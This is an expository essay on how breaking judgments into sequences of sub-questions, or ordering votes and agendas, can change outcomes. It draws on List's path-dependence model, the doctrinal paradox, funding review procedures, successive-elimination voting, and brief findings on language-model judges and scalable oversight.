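# Path dependence when hard judgments are broken into sequences of simpler questions

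## How a series of small questions can change the answer to a large one

People often break large judgments into smaller ones. A court takes a claim issue by issue. A teacher marks an essay for its argument, then for its style, and adds the marks. This usually makes the judgment easier and leaves a record that others can check, but it can also change the result. The same judge in the same case may answer yes when asked the whole question but reach a no by answering its parts, or may reach different answers depending on which part came first. Political theorists, economists and psychologists have studied this for decades. AI researchers took it up later, because they now ask people and programs to judge long pieces of work one small question at a time.

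Take a committee that must decide whether to fund a research proposal. The members could read it, talk it over and vote on it as it stands. That is a *holistic judgment*: one question and one answer, with no separate answers to parts. Or the chair could put four yes/no questions to them:

- Is the research important?
- Is the plan workable?
- Does the team have the skills and equipment?
- Is the budget large enough?

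The chair announces that the proposal wins the money if all four answers are yes. A *decomposition* like this replaces one judgment with several narrower questions, and a *combination rule* then turns the answers into a verdict. Other rules could require only a majority of yes answers, or take an average if the members gave marks. The *path* is the order in which the committee takes up the questions, and four questions allow 24 paths.

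Real funders work much this way. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, regrouped its review criteria in 2025 around three questions, worded in its *Reviewer Guide* as "Should it be done?", "Can it be done well?" and "Are the expertise and resources in place to do it?" But NIH only partly decomposes the judgment. Each reviewer also gives an overall score and may weigh the parts differently so long as they explain why, so NIH leaves the combination rule to each reviewer. The assigned reviewers announce a preliminary overall score before anyone discusses the parts.

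### Split effects

A *split effect* occurs when judging a case as a whole gives a different answer from judging it through a series of simpler questions, or when two such series give different answers. A small change can cause one. For example, if a committee chair leaves the budget question off the list, a proposal whose only fault is its budget will pass.

Even when the questions stay the same, the rule for combining the answers can change the result. Under the *Evaluation Form* (2025) for Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, a grant proposal normally needs at least 3 marks out of 5 on each of three criteria and at least 10 in total. A proposal with marks of 5, 5 and 2 therefore fails, despite its total of 12. A funder who looked only at the total would pass it. NIH leans towards the more forgiving approach. Under its *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, an application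 need not be strong in every category to earn a good overall score.

Suppose the committee decides by vote and has three members, each of whom thinks a proposal deserves money only if all four answers are yes.

| | Important? | Workable? | Team? | Budget? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
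| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The proposal wins if the committee votes question by question, because every question passes, but it loses two to one if the committee votes on the proposal as a whole. All three members are consistent, and none changes an opinion between the two votes. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) describes the same pattern in a court of three judges, where it is known as the doctrinal paradox.

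### When order can matter

None of these cases depends on order. *Path dependence* is the narrower phenomenon in which the same judge reaches different final answers on the same case by different paths. The term is used more loosely in history and economics. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) complained that it had come to mean little more than that the past matters, and he separated processes in which the order of past events matters from those in which only the set of events does. A similar distinction applies to the committee's procedure. There is a split effect if adding the budget question changes the verdict wherever it appears in the list, and path dependence if moving it from the end of the list to the start changes the verdict.

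The order of the sub-questions often cannot change the verdict. A judge's *initial disposition* on a sub-question, to use List's term, is the answer the judge would give when considering that question by itself. If the judge always answers according to this disposition, each answer depends only on the case and the question, so every path produces the same four pairs of question and answer. A combination rule that uses those pairs but not their position in the sequence must then return the same verdict on all 24 paths. The rule can still weight the questions differently, for example by counting importance double, as long as it does so wherever importance comes in the list.

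Judges sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions, so two runs through the same list can produce different verdicts even when the order is the same. In that case the argument holds only for the probability of each verdict, and only if the random variation in the answer to one question is independent of the variation in the others. Anyone testing for path dependence therefore needs to know how often the verdict changes when the order stays the same.

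So if the combination rule does not depend on order, path dependence can arise only if earlier answers shift or constrain later ones, or determine which questions the committee asks.

Earlier answers can logically constrain later ones. Suppose the members, taking each question alone, would call the plan workable and the budget too small, and would answer yes to the other two questions. They also firmly accept that a plan without enough money is not workable. If the plan comes up first, they answer yes. Answering no on the budget would then contradict that decision, so if they honour it, they answer yes again and the proposal wins. If the budget comes up first, they answer no and the proposal fails. List's model assumes that earlier decisions bind later ones in this way, and he proved that different paths can then lead to contradictory outcomes exactly when the judgments the members are initially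 disposed to make cannot all be true together.

An earlier answer can also influence a later one without logically determining it. Psychologists call this a halo effect when a rater's impression of one quality affects the marks for others. A committee that has just agreed that a team is brilliant may judge its plan more favourably. NIH had a related concern when it stopped marking expertise and asked only whether it was "sufficient", because it wanted to limit the influence of general scientific reputation.

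Giving the questions to different people can keep one answer from influencing another, since an evaluator who sees only budgets has no opinion of the team to carry over. *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation* (Wang, Baharav and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of dividing the work. Each evaluator either read the complete files of a few applicants or saw fewer attributes of more applicants. Each arrangement was more accurate than the other under certain conditions.

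The other source of path dependence is that committees tend to stop before asking every question. If every answer must be yes, stopping at the first no is harmless because the verdict is already settled. But suppose a proposal needs at least three yes answers, and the committee still drops any proposal that gets a no on the first question. A proposal whose only fault is its budget then passes if the budget question comes last and fails if it comes first. The committee answers each question as it would in isolation, but it asks fewer questions when the budget comes first.

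Horizon Europe's two-stage calls come close to this. At the first stage, evaluators mark only some aspects of excellence and impact, and the threshold for each is raised to 4. Suppose a proposal would get 3.5 for excellence and 5 for everything else. It would pass every threshold in a single-stage call, with 13.5 marks, but in a two-stage call it fails the first stage and nobody marks its implementation. If the first stage had covered impact and implementation instead, with the same thresholds, the proposal would have gone through. The sum of the two marks must also reach a threshold, normally 8 or 8.5, which the organisers set after the marking according to how much money the surviving proposals request. Whether a proposal's implementation gets marked therefore depends partly on who else applied. NIH has also ended some reviews early. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score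 and Funding Outcomes* reports that, under the criteria NIH used before 2025, applications that reviewers did not select for discussion never received a final overall score.

### Three fields that study the matter

*Choice architecture* is the design of how options are presented, including their number, their wording and which one takes effect if the person choosing does nothing. Its basic finding is that presentation affects choice. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) discuss an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other was a gamble. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain one. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and 78% chose the gamble. Gold and List suggest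 that the wording changes the order in which people work through background considerations, and perhaps which ones they reach, so they come to the choice with different commitments. The percentages fit that account, but they would be the same if people simply reacted differently to the words "saved" and "die".

A committee that can fund only one of many proposals usually chooses by elimination. In the economics of choice, the theory of *sequential elimination* studies a chooser who cannot weigh everything at once and so applies one criterion at a time, discarding options at each step. Suppose three proposals remain. A is the most important, B is the most workable, and C is the weakest on both counts. If the committee drops the least important proposal and then picks the more workable of the remaining two, B wins. If it instead drops the least workable and then picks the more important, A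 wins.

*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people supervise AI work that is too long, too plentiful or too difficult for them to evaluate directly. Some rely on decomposition. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, in which people supervise simpler subproblems and recombine the results. These methods remain largely research ideas. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that nobody has documented a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

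Much of the newest evidence on sequences of questions comes from language models. A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it writes an answer by predicting one token after another. It bases each prediction on its *context*, which includes the instructions, the user's questions and its own replies so far. When the model answers the fourth question in a conversation, its input therefore includes its answers to the first three.

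Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how an earlier answer affects a later one. He placed either Yes or No in the model's previous turn, as its answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", and then asked a different question about the same thing, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The two conversations differed in a single token. Across 22 models and 3,600 pairs of questions, that token changed the odds of the second answer, towards agreement for some pairs and away from it for others. Because Armstrong chose the first answer himself, the effect can't be explained by a single opinion that supports both answers, as it could be when a person says yes twice. The change in the odds may still be too small to reverse the second answer.

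Whoever runs the model can remove this influence by asking each question in a new conversation. This takes a few extra runs of the program and provides the isolation that the invariance argument requires, which a committee of people can only approximate. Researchers do something similar with *judge models*, language models that grade the output of other systems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave judge models one criterion at a time in its main runs, partly to avoid halo effects. Other runs presented all the criteria together, and the researchers repeated a tenth of those to measure how much the verdicts varied from run to run.

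### Whether a changed answer is a worse one

A verdict is not worse just because a different procedure would have changed it. If two procedures give opposite answers to a question that has a right answer, one of the answers is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Stability does not guarantee quality either, since a committee that rejects everything reaches the same verdict under any procedure.

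The best standard for judging an answer is a known truth. Funding committees rarely have one, because they seldom learn how the projects they turned down would have gone. Researchers can instead choose questions with known answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) did this for a set of safety-related tasks in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They found that groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time unaided and 64.5% when a model divided the task into subtasks for them. The gain is hard to attribute to the splitting, because the model also filled in many of the sub-answers.

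When there is no answer key, an expert's verdict can be used instead, but the expert also followed some procedure. An expert who gave one overall mark may agree more with judges who did the same, and an expert who filled in a form may agree more with judges who filled in a form, regardless of which group is more accurate.

One can check consistency across paths without an answer key or an expert by asking the questions in two orders and comparing the results. Agreement between different judges is a related measure. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) used it after NIH had refused to adopt separate ratings, saying that nobody had tested them on scientific material. People rated convention talks either with one overall mark or with a mark on each of five criteria. Those who gave separate marks agreed with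 one another more in four of six sessions, significantly so in three. A second study, with posters, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. Some of that advantage may be arithmetic, since combining five marks averages out errors that remain in a single mark. Raters can also agree closely because they share a bias.

Judgments can also become more consistent without agreeing more with experts. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judge models tend to choose scores at particular positions in the list of options. Averaging over balanced orders of the list cancels this bias, but it reliably brought the models closer to human raters only when the bias had been strong.

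## Yes/no questions that logically constrain one another

The committee that had to approve the budget because it had already approved a plan is one example of a general model that the political theorist Christian List circulated in 2002 and published in 2004. The model covers individuals as well as groups and gives the exact conditions under which the order of yes/no questions can change the answers.

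The model starts with a finite set of claims and their negations. Some claims may connect others, such as "if the budget is too small, the plan is not workable". For each claim, the judge has an initial disposition to accept it or not to accept it. Not accepting a claim is weaker than accepting its negation, so a judge may have no view either way. The judge considers the claims one at a time, in an order called a path.

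At each step, the judge accepts the new claim if the claims she has already accepted logically imply it, and accepts its negation if they imply that. If they imply neither, she follows her initial disposition. List calls this the *priority-to-the-past rule*. A judge who follows it never accepts contradictory claims, even if her initial dispositions were inconsistent.

The path can order claims by time or by importance, with the most important first. When the order is by time, the rule suits a court that must follow precedent, a government that would lose credibility by breaking a promise, or anyone else who would lose too much by reversing a decision.

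### One person, two conclusions

List's example for a single person concerns compulsory national service. Taking each of these claims by itself, the person would accept all five:

- *Freedom*: young people should be free to decide their own life plans after school.
- *Crime*: national service reduces crime by young people.
- *Service*: national service is justifiable.
- *Freedom rules out service*: if young people should be free to decide, national service is not justifiable.
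- *Less crime justifies service*: if national service reduces crime by young people, it is justifiable.

| Step | Starting from freedom | Starting from crime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freedom: yes | Crime: yes |
| 2 | Freedom rules out service: yes | Less crime justifies service: yes |
| 3 | Service: no (against his disposition) | Service: yes |
| 4 | Crime: yes | Freedom rules out service: yes |
| 5 | Less crime justifies service: no (against his disposition) | Freedom: no (against his disposition) |

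On one path the person rejects national service and has to deny that a fall in crime would justify it. On the other he supports national service and has to deny that young people should be free to decide. Both times he has the same dispositions, starts from claims he finds plausible and makes only valid inferences. He was never disposed to accept a claim together with its negation, so he could easily have overlooked the conflict. It appears only when he works out that the two claims about crime imply that service is justifiable and the two about freedom imply that it isn't.

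A group can get into the same position even if all its members are consistent. List imagines a government of three.

| | More for education? | More for health? | More for defence? | Higher taxes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Member 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three members agree that the government can afford two of the increases without raising taxes, but not three. They take a majority vote on each item unless earlier decisions have settled it. If taxes come up in January, they unanimously rule out a rise. They approve more money for education in February and for health in March, and in April they have to refuse more for defence, although a majority wants it. If taxes come up last, they approve all three increases and then have to raise taxes, which every member opposes.

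Any three of the four majority verdicts are compatible, but all four together are not. So in each of the 24 possible orders, the government follows its majority on the first three items and goes against it on the last.

### The exact condition

A judge's dispositions are *strongly consistent* if all the claims she is disposed to accept could be true together. They violate strong consistency with respect to a given claim if one consistent set of claims she is disposed to accept implies it and another such set implies its negation. List calls a judge's dispositions *strongly path dependent* with respect to a claim if she accepts the claim on one path and accepts its negation on another. He proved that, for any given claim, this happens if and only if her dispositions violate strong consistency with respect to that claim.

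To prove this, suppose one consistent set implies the claim and another implies its negation. If the path begins with the first set, the judge accepts its members one after another, since none of them conflict, and then has to accept the claim. If the path begins with the second set, she has to accept the negation. Conversely, suppose two paths lead to opposite answers. Everything a judge accepts is either something she was disposed to accept or a consequence of such things. So each answer follows from a set of claims she was disposed to accept, and the claims in the two sets cannot all be true, because the sets have contradictory consequences.

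A strongly consistent judge can still give different answers on different paths, though never contradictory ones. Suppose she would accept that a contract is valid and that a valid contract obliges the buyer to pay, but has no view on whether the buyer must pay. If that question comes first, she leaves it open and doesn't return to it after accepting the other two claims. If it comes last, she says yes, because the answer follows from the two claims she has already accepted. Her dispositions lack *deductive closure*, which means being disposed to accept whatever follows from the other claims one is disposed to accept. List proved that a strongly consistent judge is path-dependent in this weaker sense on a given claim if and only if deductive closure fails for that claim.

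For a judge who leans exactly one way on every question, being inconsistent and failing to accept what follows from her other views amount to the same thing. If she doesn't accept something that follows from those views, she must be disposed to accept its negation, which is inconsistent with them.

In principle, then, an individual can avoid path dependence by being consistent and accepting what follows from her views. List left open the empirical question of how often people manage this. The government example shows that a group's decisions may be path-dependent even if none of its members' individual judgments are.

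### The doctrinal paradox

The best-known case is the doctrinal paradox, which also arose in the three-member funding committee. Peleg and Zamir (2018), in *Judgements Aggregation by a Sequential Majority Procedure*, give a version in which a defendant is legally liable if and only if a contract is valid and the defendant has broken it.

| | Contract valid? | Contract broken? | Defendant liable? |
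|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but the majority's answers, taken together, violate it. If the court uses a *premise-based procedure*, it votes on validity and breach and derives the verdict from those votes, so the defendant is liable. If it instead uses a *conclusion-based procedure*, it votes only on liability, and the defendant is not liable. Under Grossi's definition of the conclusion-based rule, the group accepts only conclusions, so this court avoids contradicting itself by taking no position on validity or breach.

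Peleg and Zamir also worked through the case with the three questions in every possible order, using majority votes and List's rule. The defendant is liable in the two orders that put liability last. In the other four, the defendant is not liable, and the court has to reject whichever premise comes last, although most of the judges accept it. Peleg and Zamir had described the paradox in *Sequential Aggregation of Judgments* (2017) as just a sign that the result depends on the order of the issues. That description fits a court that has to answer all three questions. A court that votes only on liability has also dropped two questions, so the difference between its verdict and the premise-based one is a split effect as well as an order effect.

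A voting rule other than the majority might seem to offer a way out. List proved that none does under the following conditions:

- The members may hold any combination of views, as long as each member is consistent and has an answer to every question.
- The rule counts all members equally.
- The group must reach an answer on every question.

Under any voting rule, the order of the questions will then change the outcome for some combinations of views, though it may not matter for many others.

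If the order never mattered, any question could come first, and the group would answer it by its initial disposition. Those dispositions would therefore have to be complete and consistent already. Of the three judges, two accept that the contract is valid, two that the defendant broke it, and two that these things are not both true. A rule that counts judges equally and treats all claims alike must give the same result for each of the three claims. If it accepts all three, the court contradicts itself. If it accepts none, the court must still answer every question, so it has to hold that the contract is invalid and also that it is both valid and broken. A similar combination of views exists for any group of two or more.

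The argument relies on treating all claims alike, which is part of how List defines a voting rule. Dietrich and List (2007) allow each claim its own threshold in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*. In one of their examples, a government votes on three claims: a country has weapons of mass destruction, the government should act against it, and if the country has the weapons then the government should act. Only one set of thresholds always gives complete and consistent answers. It requires a unanimous vote to accept that the weapons exist, but only a single vote to accept either of the other two claims. Dietrich and List call this "a questionable aggregation rule". If the third claim is instead that the government should act if and only if the country has the weapons, no set of thresholds guarantees complete and consistent answers.

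### Changing the order, the votes or the questions

Path dependence gives power to whoever sets the order of the questions. In List's example of a government, a chair who wants more money for defence can put taxes last, and a chair who wants to prevent an increase can put defence last. The chair needs to know how the members will vote, but doesn't have to change anyone's mind.

Fixing the order in advance removes this power. Peleg and Zamir argue that every such problem has a natural order, and that in the contract case validity and breach come before liability. Some orders do look wrong. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, a majority of the government believes that the country has no weapons, a different majority wants to act, and a third accepts the principle that action is right if and only if the weapons exist. If the government votes on the weapons and then on the principle,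 it decides not to act. If it votes on action and then on the principle, it has to conclude that the weapons exist, so a judgment of fact rests on a decision about what to do. List responds to the idea of a natural order by arguing that it's still worth finding out whether the order affects the result, because if it does, the group needs a good justification for the order it uses.

Even when the order is fixed, voters can gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose List's government always takes taxes first, then education, health and defence, and that Member 3 cares most about defence. If she votes against the health increase, which she supports, it fails. The government can then follow its majority on defence, and she gets the increase she wants most. In the contract case, Judge 3 thinks the contract is invalid and so wants a verdict of not liable. Peleg and Zamir point out that he can get one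 by falsely voting that the defendant did not break the contract.

List proved that if extra support for a claim never counts against it, and the order makes no difference given the members' actual views, then no member can gain by misreporting those views. The converse can fail for a particular set of views, because the order may matter even when no single member has a decisive vote. Dietrich and List considered all possible sets of views together. They found that, with a fixed threshold for each claim and some mild technical conditions, a sequential procedure is proof against misreporting if and only if its outcome never depends on the order. A court that always uses the same order therefore still has reason to care whether a different order would change the outcome.

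A chair can also change which questions the group answers. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) describes a central bank's board. Most members think that prices won't rise, but the chair wants the board to forecast that they will. Instead of asking about prices, the chair asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth would make prices rise. Different majorities say yes to each question, and the two answers together imply that prices will rise. The chair has deliberately used the doctrinal paradox to produce a split effect without changing the order of the questions.

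Dietrich looked for voting rules that would resist this and found that two requirements matter most. First, the group's answer to each question must depend only on the members' answers to that question. Second, the group must respect any consensus among its members, even on a claim that they never voted on but that follows from each member's answers. The second requirement is demanding because if every member accepts at least one of several claims, the group must accept at least one too, even if a majority rejects each of them. Dietrich proved that, for groups of three or more, only a dictatorship meets both requirements, unless the group has at most two questions to decide or its questions are nested, as when a board asks whether prices will rise by at most 1%, by at most 2%, and so on.

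### Ways out for groups

List considers three ways for a group to avoid path dependence, each of which gives up one of the conditions in his impossibility result.

A group can drop the requirement to answer every question. If it accepts only what all its members accept, its views are consistent and deductively closed because each member's views are, and the order of the questions makes no difference. But any member can prevent an answer, so a divided group may decide very little.

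Requiring a large majority rather than unanimity is a partial remedy. Dietrich and List worked out how large the majority must be when every claim has the same threshold. It depends on the largest set of claims that cannot all be true but become consistent if any one is removed. If that set has *z* members and the group has *n*, a claim needs more than *n* − *n*/*z* votes. In the contract case the largest set has three members: the contract is valid, the defendant broke it, and the first two claims are not both true. A court of nine therefore needs seven votes to accept a claim. If each of the three claims got seven votes, there would be at most six dissenting votes in all. But every consistent judge rejects at least one of the three, which makes at least nine, so the court can never accept them all.

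This threshold prevents contradictory outcomes but not the weaker form of path dependence. Suppose seven of the nine judges find the contract valid, seven find that the defendant broke it, and only five find both. If the court considers liability last, it infers the answer from the other two, but if it considers liability first, neither side has the required seven votes and the question stays open. The threshold also rises toward unanimity as the set of connected claims grows. In List's government, the four spending and tax verdicts conflict only when combined with the claim that three increases require higher taxes. With five claims in the set, each needs more than four fifths of the votes to be accepted, which in a government of three means all of them.

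A group can instead stop counting its members equally and adopt the views of one member whose answers are consistent with one another. The order of the questions then has no effect, but the group ignores everyone else's opinions.

The remaining possibility is that the members can be arranged in a line so that, on every claim, all those in favour are on one side of all those against. List calls this *unidimensional alignment*. If the number of members is odd, majority voting then reproduces the views of the person in the middle, and the group is consistent because that person is. His example has five members deciding the same spending questions. The two at one end support every increase, including higher taxes. The middle member supports more for education and health but not for defence or taxes. The next supports only education, and the last opposes every increase. Majority voting gives the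 middle member's answers whatever order the questions are taken in.

The three judges in the contract case can't form such a line. To keep the two sides apart on validity and on breach, Judge 1 has to stand between the others, but then the only judge in favour of liability has an opponent on each side. The nested questions about inflation always allow a line, from the member who expects the smallest rise to the one who expects the largest. List thinks alignment is plausible where people disagree along a single dimension, such as from liberal to conservative. A group that imposed alignment would have to forbid some combinations of opinions. List called alignment a promising route and left the question of how often real groups are aligned to later research.

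### Framing as a change of path

Gold and List use this model to develop their suggestion that a change of wording affects the answer by changing the path. They treat a choice between two options as a yes/no question about whether one is better than the other, which the person reaches after considering various background claims. On their account, a framing effect requires both a logical and an empirical condition. The logical condition is that the person's dispositions are inconsistent with respect to the final question, so that some path leads to yes and another to no. The empirical condition is that the two descriptions actually lead the person to follow two such paths.

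In the disease problem, they suppose that people accept two principles: saving some lives for certain is better than risking saving nobody, and a chance that nobody dies is better than condemning some people to certain death. Each sounds reasonable, but the two lead to opposite choices between the same programmes. People think of the first principle when the programmes are described in terms of lives saved and the second when they are described in terms of deaths, and they stop thinking once a preference follows.

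Gold and List explain preference reversals in the same way. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave people pairs of bets with similar expected values. In one pair, the first bet had an 80% chance of winning $2 and a 20% chance of losing $1, and the second had a 20% chance of winning $9 and an 80% chance of losing 50 cents. Both are worth $1.40 on average. People tended to choose the first bet but ask a higher price for the second. When the researchers repeated the study in a casino, 81% of those who chose the safer bet in pairs like this one put a higher price on the riskier one. Gold and List suggest that people start from the chance of winning when they choose and from the size of the prize when they set a price.

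The bets support the empirical condition better than the disease problem does. Gold and List cite a study by Schkade and Johnson, who recorded how long people looked at each piece of information. People who reversed their preferences spent more of their time on the payoffs when pricing bets than when choosing between them. Gold and List's account requires this kind of shift in attention, but the shift doesn't show that people reason from one claim to the next. Gold and List also have to assume that choosing a bet and pricing it answer the same question.

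There is no comparable evidence for the disease problem, and no individual answered both versions. The usual explanation is that people avoid risk when they think about gains and seek it when they think about losses. Gold and List's two proposed principles nearly restate that pattern. A better test would keep the wording fixed and vary only the order in which people consider the background claims.

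### Degrees of belief and second thoughts

The model allows only acceptance or non-acceptance. List says in a footnote that this suits questions of value better than questions of fact, and that one could extend the model to degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The restriction matters because rounding probabilities to yes or no can itself create an inconsistency.

Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that a proposal meets each of four independent requirements. She should then be only 41% sure that it meets them all. If she says yes to whatever she thinks more likely than not, she is disposed to say yes to every requirement and no to the proposal. These dispositions are inconsistent even though her probabilities are coherent, so List's theorem applies. If she follows the priority-to-the-past rule and begins with the requirements, she has to approve the proposal. If she begins with the proposal, she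 rejects it and then has to deny whichever requirement comes last. If she had multiplied the four probabilities instead, she would have reached 41% in any order. A person whose verdict depends on the order may therefore have reasoned clearly and lost information only when turning her probabilities into yes/no answers.

The other strong assumption is that the judge never revises an earlier answer. List mentions the opposite rule, priority to the present, under which the judge follows her disposition on the new claim and revises earlier answers to fit. Order can still matter under that rule. If List's government considered taxes last, it would refuse the tax rise and cancel one of the spending increases it had already approved. If it considered defence last, it would approve more for defence and then have to cut education or health or raise taxes. It would also need a way to decide which earlier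 answer to give up.

When a group learns something new, it should ideally reach the same view whether its members revise their opinions and vote again or the group revises its existing collective view directly. When the claims have non-trivial logical connections, no voting rule with the usual properties guarantees this under any reasonable revision method. Some premise-based procedures achieve it, but only with revision methods designed to match them.

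A judge can remove the effect of order by collecting all her initial answers before resolving any conflict, then giving up the answer with the least support. List's government would then keep its unanimous decision against higher taxes and drop one of the three spending increases. But each increase has two votes out of three, so the government would still need some other reason to choose which one to drop.

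## Choosing one option by successive elimination

Many decisions involve choosing one of several options rather than answering a list of yes/no questions. A committee with three candidates for one job can vote between two of them and then between the winner and the third, and a shopper can compare products the same way. The option chosen may depend on which comparison comes first.

The standard example has three voters and three options.

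| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a *cycle*. No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so this is the kind of inconsistency that List's theorem describes.

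If two options meet first and the winner then meets the third, there are three possible agendas.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |

The option that enters last always wins, because a majority prefers it to whichever option wins the first vote. A chair who wants C to win therefore only has to introduce it last. People have known since ancient times that order can decide a vote, according to *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (Barberà and Gerber, 2017), which cites a letter that Pliny the Younger wrote in AD 105.

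### Amendment and successive agendas

The votes in the table follow an *amendment agenda*, in which the group votes between two options, then between the winner and the next option on the list, and so on through the list. Under a *successive agenda*, the group votes yes or no on one option at a time. The first option approved wins, and if the group rejects all the others, the last one wins by default. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, associates amendment agendas with British and American legislatures and successive agendas with the parliaments of continental Europe.

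Sincere voting has a clear meaning in an amendment agenda, where at each step a voter supports whichever of the two options she prefers, but its meaning is less clear in a successive agenda. If a voter's second choice comes up first, voting yes may rule out her favourite, and voting no may lead to the option she likes least. Barberà and Gerber therefore assume that voters are strategic, meaning they know one another's preferences and look ahead to where each vote would lead.

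The winner in the three-voter cycle changes if voters look ahead. Suppose A meets B first and C enters last. A would lose to C in the second vote, but B would beat C, so the first vote is really a choice between C and B. Voter 1 therefore votes for B, although she prefers A, and B wins. A chair who put C last to help it win, expecting sincere votes, gets B instead. C wins if A enters last, and A wins if B enters last. Under a successive agenda, strategic voters choose whichever option comes first. If A comes first, for example, they know that rejecting it would lead to B, and a majority prefers A. The chair can still make any of the three options win under either procedure, but has to place it differently than for sincere voters.

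With more options, the successive procedure gives the chair more power. In an example from Barberà and Gerber, three voters rank four options Y-X-W-Z, W-Z-Y-X and Z-Y-X-W. All three prefer Y to X, yet X wins if the options come up in the order X, W, Z, Y. The reasoning runs backwards from the end:

- If only Z and Y were left, Z would win.
- Rejecting W would therefore lead to Z, and a majority prefers W, so the group would approve W.
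- Rejecting X would therefore lead to W, and a majority prefers X, so the group approves X.

Under an amendment agenda, no order makes X win, because Y beats both X and W, and W is the only option that X beats. Barberà and Gerber proved that any option that can win under some order of the amendment procedure can also win under some order of the successive procedure. The example shows that the converse is false.

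Real agendas often have neither form. Much of the early theory considered only amendment agendas and concluded that strategic voting greatly reduces the chair's power. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) objected that committees and the US Congress often use other types. They showed that the chair has more influence when all the agenda types common in parliamentary practice are allowed, even if everyone votes strategically.

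A preliminary vote can change which option wins. In an example agenda from *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025), the group first decides whether to strike A from the list. If it keeps A, it votes between B and C, then between the winner and A. If it strikes A, it votes only between B and C. In the three-voter cycle, strategic voters know that keeping A leads to C and striking it leads to B. A majority prefers B to C, so the group strikes A and chooses B. Without the preliminary vote, C would have won.

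### When one option beats all the others

A *Condorcet winner* is an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, taken one at a time. If such an option exists and people vote sincerely in an amendment agenda, it wins whatever the order, because it beats every option it meets.

Strategic voters who know one another's preferences also choose the Condorcet winner under either procedure, because at each step a majority supports the branch that leads to it. Barberà and Gerber also proved the converse, that if there is no Condorcet winner, some change of order changes the result. They found that a simple majority makes the order irrelevant for the widest range of preferences, but that when the order does matter, another voting threshold sometimes leaves the chair fewer outcomes to choose from.

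If options lie on a line from left to right and each voter prefers options closer to her own position, the middle voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. When options differ in two or more dimensions, such as spending on schools and on roads, there usually isn't one. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that in that case a chair who chooses the sequence of proposals can lead sincere voters to almost any result.

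Even a Condorcet winner may lose in a successive agenda if voters don't look ahead. Suppose three voters rank the options A-B-C, C-B-A and B-A-C, and each approves an option only if it is their favourite among those left. B is the Condorcet winner because it beats both A and C in direct votes. But if B comes up first, it gets only one vote and is eliminated, and A then beats C. If A or C comes up first, B wins.

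A Condorcet winner can also lose in an amendment agenda if strategic voters are unsure of one another's preferences. *Strategic Voting and the Degree of Path-Dependence* (Lehtinen, 2014) gives an example with no cycle, using numbers to represent how much each voter values each option.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

B is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival by two votes to one. Suppose A meets B first, and all three voters think B would have a 70% chance of beating C and A would have a 90% chance. For voters 1 and 2, supporting B is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and supporting A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They vote for A, which wins and then beats C. If B enters last, it wins, because voters have no later round to consider.

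Lehtinen admits that he picked these beliefs to make the point. The result isn't clearly bad, though. A's total value to the three voters is 2.8 and B's is 2, so if their values can be added, the voters do better under the order that defeats the Condorcet winner.

To see how common this is, Lehtinen simulated elections with 201 voters and random preferences. He measured path dependence by squaring the share of agendas under which each option wins, adding the squares, and subtracting the sum from one. The result is zero if one option wins under every agenda, and two thirds in the three-voter cycle with sincere voting. With six options, 69.9% of the simulated elections had a Condorcet winner. In these, path dependence was zero under sincere voting but usually well above zero under strategic voting. In elections without a Condorcet winner, strategic voting reduced path dependence because it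 concentrated votes on the option with the highest total value. Across all the elections, strategic voting increased path dependence on average. Real preferences are not random, so the average effect could be different in a real legislature.

A Condorcet winner can still be chosen under uncertainty. In *The Art of Compromising*, Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2019) modelled a legislature choosing among two extreme positions and a compromise, where members have private information about which is best. They found that an amendment agenda always selects the option that would be the Condorcet winner if everyone had all the information.

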